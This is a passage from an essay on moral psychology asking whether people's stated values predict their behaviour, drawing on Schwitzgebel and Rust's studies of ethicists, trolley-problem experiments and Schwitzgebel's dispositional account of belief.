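| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say regular voting is good | 90% | 85% | 89% |
| Votes per year in official records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Say not consistently answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Share of test emails answered | 62% | 59% | 58% |
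| Say a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Average share of income that donors said they gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

(The voting and email figures include some professors who didn't return the survey.)

The ethicists had stricter opinions about meat and charity than the professors in other fields, but they behaved much the same. Meat was a partial exception, since 27% of ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, about twice the share among professors outside philosophy. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) pools 17 measures of conduct, including talking during lectures and failing to return library books. On average, 30% of ethicists and 31% of other philosophers acted in the arguably wrong way.

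Ethicists were no more consistent either. Across all the issues, the correlation between opinions and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for everyone else. Ethicists were the most consistent of the three groups on voting and the least consistent on charity. These results count against the theory that studying ethics helps people live by their values. They also count against the theory that ethicists mainly use their training to justify what they already do, because then their opinions should have matched their conduct unusually well.

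The test emails gave the clearest evidence that people's accounts of their own conduct can be wrong. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and who received all three test emails at a confirmed address, only 31% answered all three. A professor who answered 95% of her student emails would have had an 86% chance of answering all three. Some explained later that by "students" they had meant students whose names they recognised, which may excuse a few. Professors who thought it was bad to leave some student emails unanswered replied to 63% of the test emails, compared with 61% for the others.

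By contrast, the professors described their voting accurately. Almost all of those who said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election really had, so we can't assume that people always exaggerate their virtues.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted suspicious-looking answers, such as a claim to belong to a professional society that had no record of the person. Philosophers who gave two or more condemned dishonesty in surveys slightly more strongly than the others did. They somewhat resemble Batson's students who flipped a coin to be fair and then took the better task anyway.

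The ethicists who ate meat may well have meant what they said. On the nine-point scale, where 5 was neutral and 3 was "somewhat morally bad", their average rating for eating meat was 4.0. Many of them may have thought it only slightly wrong, and even an internalist can accept that a slight motive will often be weaker than the desire to eat meat. Twelve of the professors gave eating meat the worst possible rating, and none of them had eaten it at their last evening meal. If they had been as likely to eat it as everyone else, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. How strongly someone holds a value seems to matter a good deal, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure that.

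Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. On most issues, ethicists again behaved no better than other academics, and on some they had more lenient opinions. The exception was meat, which ethicists disapproved of more strongly and reported eating less of. But the American and European samples differed from each other much more than ethicists differed from their colleagues, so where professors live may affect how much meat they eat more than what they teach does.

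### Worse than they say, or better?

A correlation between stated values and behaviour shows whether people who profess a value more strongly also act on it more, not whether people in general live up to what they say. If everyone gave exactly half as much to charity as they claimed, claims and gifts would correlate perfectly even though every claim was false.

Some experiments have looked for such a general bias by comparing what people say they would do with what they do. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let volunteers keep money if they allowed another person to receive painful electric shocks. The volunteers kept more of the money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

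In a 2009 experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues, a black man slightly bumped a white man on his way out of the room. Both were actors. In some versions, the white man then made a racist remark about him. People who read about this or watched it on video expected to be very upset, and 17% thought they would choose the white man as their partner for the next task. Among people who were in the room, 63% chose him, and they reported little distress.

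Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould found the opposite in 2011. They gave students a mathematics test on a computer and told them that, because of a fault, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer. Other students only predicted how often they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others had predicted. They also showed stronger bodily signs of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat, which statistically accounted for the difference between predicted and actual cheating.

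All three results make sense if people who imagine a choice leave out some of what they would feel. Imaginary money is easy to turn down. Snubbing a racist is easy to imagine if you forget how awkward it is to make a scene, and cheating is easy to imagine if you forget how nervous it would make you. Whether people behave better or worse than they predict would then depend on which feeling they left out. The man with the gun may have thought about the money in advance, but not about how it would feel to aim at someone.

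It is less clear that the students were nervous for moral reasons. Some may have felt that cheating was wrong, while others may have been afraid that the researchers would notice. Students may also have predicted too much cheating because they thought most people would cheat. Research on the norm of self-interest suggests that people tend to overestimate how selfish others are, and some may make the same assumption about themselves.

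People aren't reliably better or worse than they claim, so the man's friends have no general rule for correcting what he says about himself.

### A trolley problem with real shocks

For some choices, people disagree about which option is better, so when someone's actions differ from their words, it isn't obvious whether they acted better or worse than they said they would. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

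Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, recreated the trolley problem with mice. Students saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five would apparently get a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse got a shock.) Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 students who only read about the choice, 34% said they would not press it.

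The students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas, such as the original trolley problem. Those judgements predicted what they said they would do about imaginary mice but not what they did about real ones. Their scores for empathy, psychopathy and moral identity didn't predict the real choice either. However, students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save many felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

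People's principles may still have influenced the real choice. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of sacrificing the single mouse by 2.14 in the imaginary case and by 1.35 in the real one, but both figures are so uncertain that the true effects could easily be the same. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculate that they had a 97% chance of detecting a link in the real case as strong as the one in the imaginary case. A link that strong is therefore unlikely, but a weaker one could still exist. Bialek (2019) also disputes the view that imaginary dilemmas tell us little about real decisions.

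A larger experiment with human victims did find a link. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive painful but safe electric shocks or have a third person receive one instead. To choose the third person, participants had to walk up to them, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder. Answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately predict" the real choices, according to the paper, though Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

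Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision. Many of these people were following a clear principle, that the same people shouldn't suffer twice, though an observer might conclude that they had no settled principles. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Others had reasons that the usual theories don't mention. One participant spared the person sitting alone because the other two at least had each other.

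A person can therefore act inconsistently while following a consistent value. Nobody could have discovered this from the participants' choices alone, so here their explanations were more useful than their conduct.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether 301 people's answers to imaginary trolley problems predicted their choices four or five years later, when the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonus payments. The earlier answers helped predict who would always minimize the number of lost payments and who would sometimes let more payments be lost by doing nothing. There was weaker evidence that the earlier answers predicted other choices.

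It is impressive that any link lasted so long, but it may not reflect people's values. Participants who did better on a set of trick questions, which are easier to get right if you check your first answer, were less likely to destroy payments needlessly. Some of those who let money be lost for no reason may have been careless on both occasions. Dickinson suggests that a tendency to reflect may explain part of the link.

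### Describing someone whose words and deeds don't match

Suppose a professor says that eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak. Her colleagues could describe her in several ways, each predicting something different about her.

She may be insincere, and say this only because her friends are vegetarians. If so, she would probably say something different to farmers or in an anonymous survey.

She may be weak-willed. If so, we would expect some regret, or at least some effort to avoid steakhouses. If a friend offered to order for her in advance, she might well accept.

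She may also be deceiving herself. Perhaps she believes she hardly ever eats meat, as many professors apparently believed they answered every email. A month of restaurant bills should then surprise her, whereas it would only embarrass someone weak-willed.

All three descriptions assume a definite answer to whether she holds the value, but Schwitzgebel has argued that often there isn't one. On his dispositional account, believing something is more like having a personality trait than storing a sentence in one's head. A person who believes something is disposed to act, speak, feel and notice things as people with that belief typically do. Someone can have many of these dispositions and lack others, just as a man can be talkative with friends and silent at parties. It would be misleading to say simply that such a man is or isn't an extravert.

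In a 2010 paper, Schwitzgebel gives the example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But black students seldom strike her as bright, and she is surprised when one of them makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks she is somewhere between believing in racial equality and not believing in it, so an accurate account would describe how she judges and how she reacts instead of saying that she does or doesn't believe it.

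The philosopher Tamar Gendler would disagree. She would say that Juliet fully believes the races are equal, but also has an automatic response that conflicts with her belief, which Gendler calls an "alief". This would explain why Juliet would be ashamed of her reactions and try to correct them. Schwitzgebel can reply that shame is one more disposition that goes with the belief, and that it doesn't cancel out the dispositions that go against it.

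His account extends easily to values. The professor with the steak might argue for vegetarianism, feel uneasy in a butcher's shop and vote for stricter rules on farming, yet eat beef four times a week. On this view, once her colleagues know all this, they have nothing more to find out about whether she really thinks eating meat is wrong.

The man with the gun could likewise be only partly indifferent to strangers. He talks as if their deaths meant nothing to him and was ready to profit from one, but he couldn't cause it himself. Squeamishness could also have stopped him, though, so his friends would still have to look at how he treats strangers the rest of the time.
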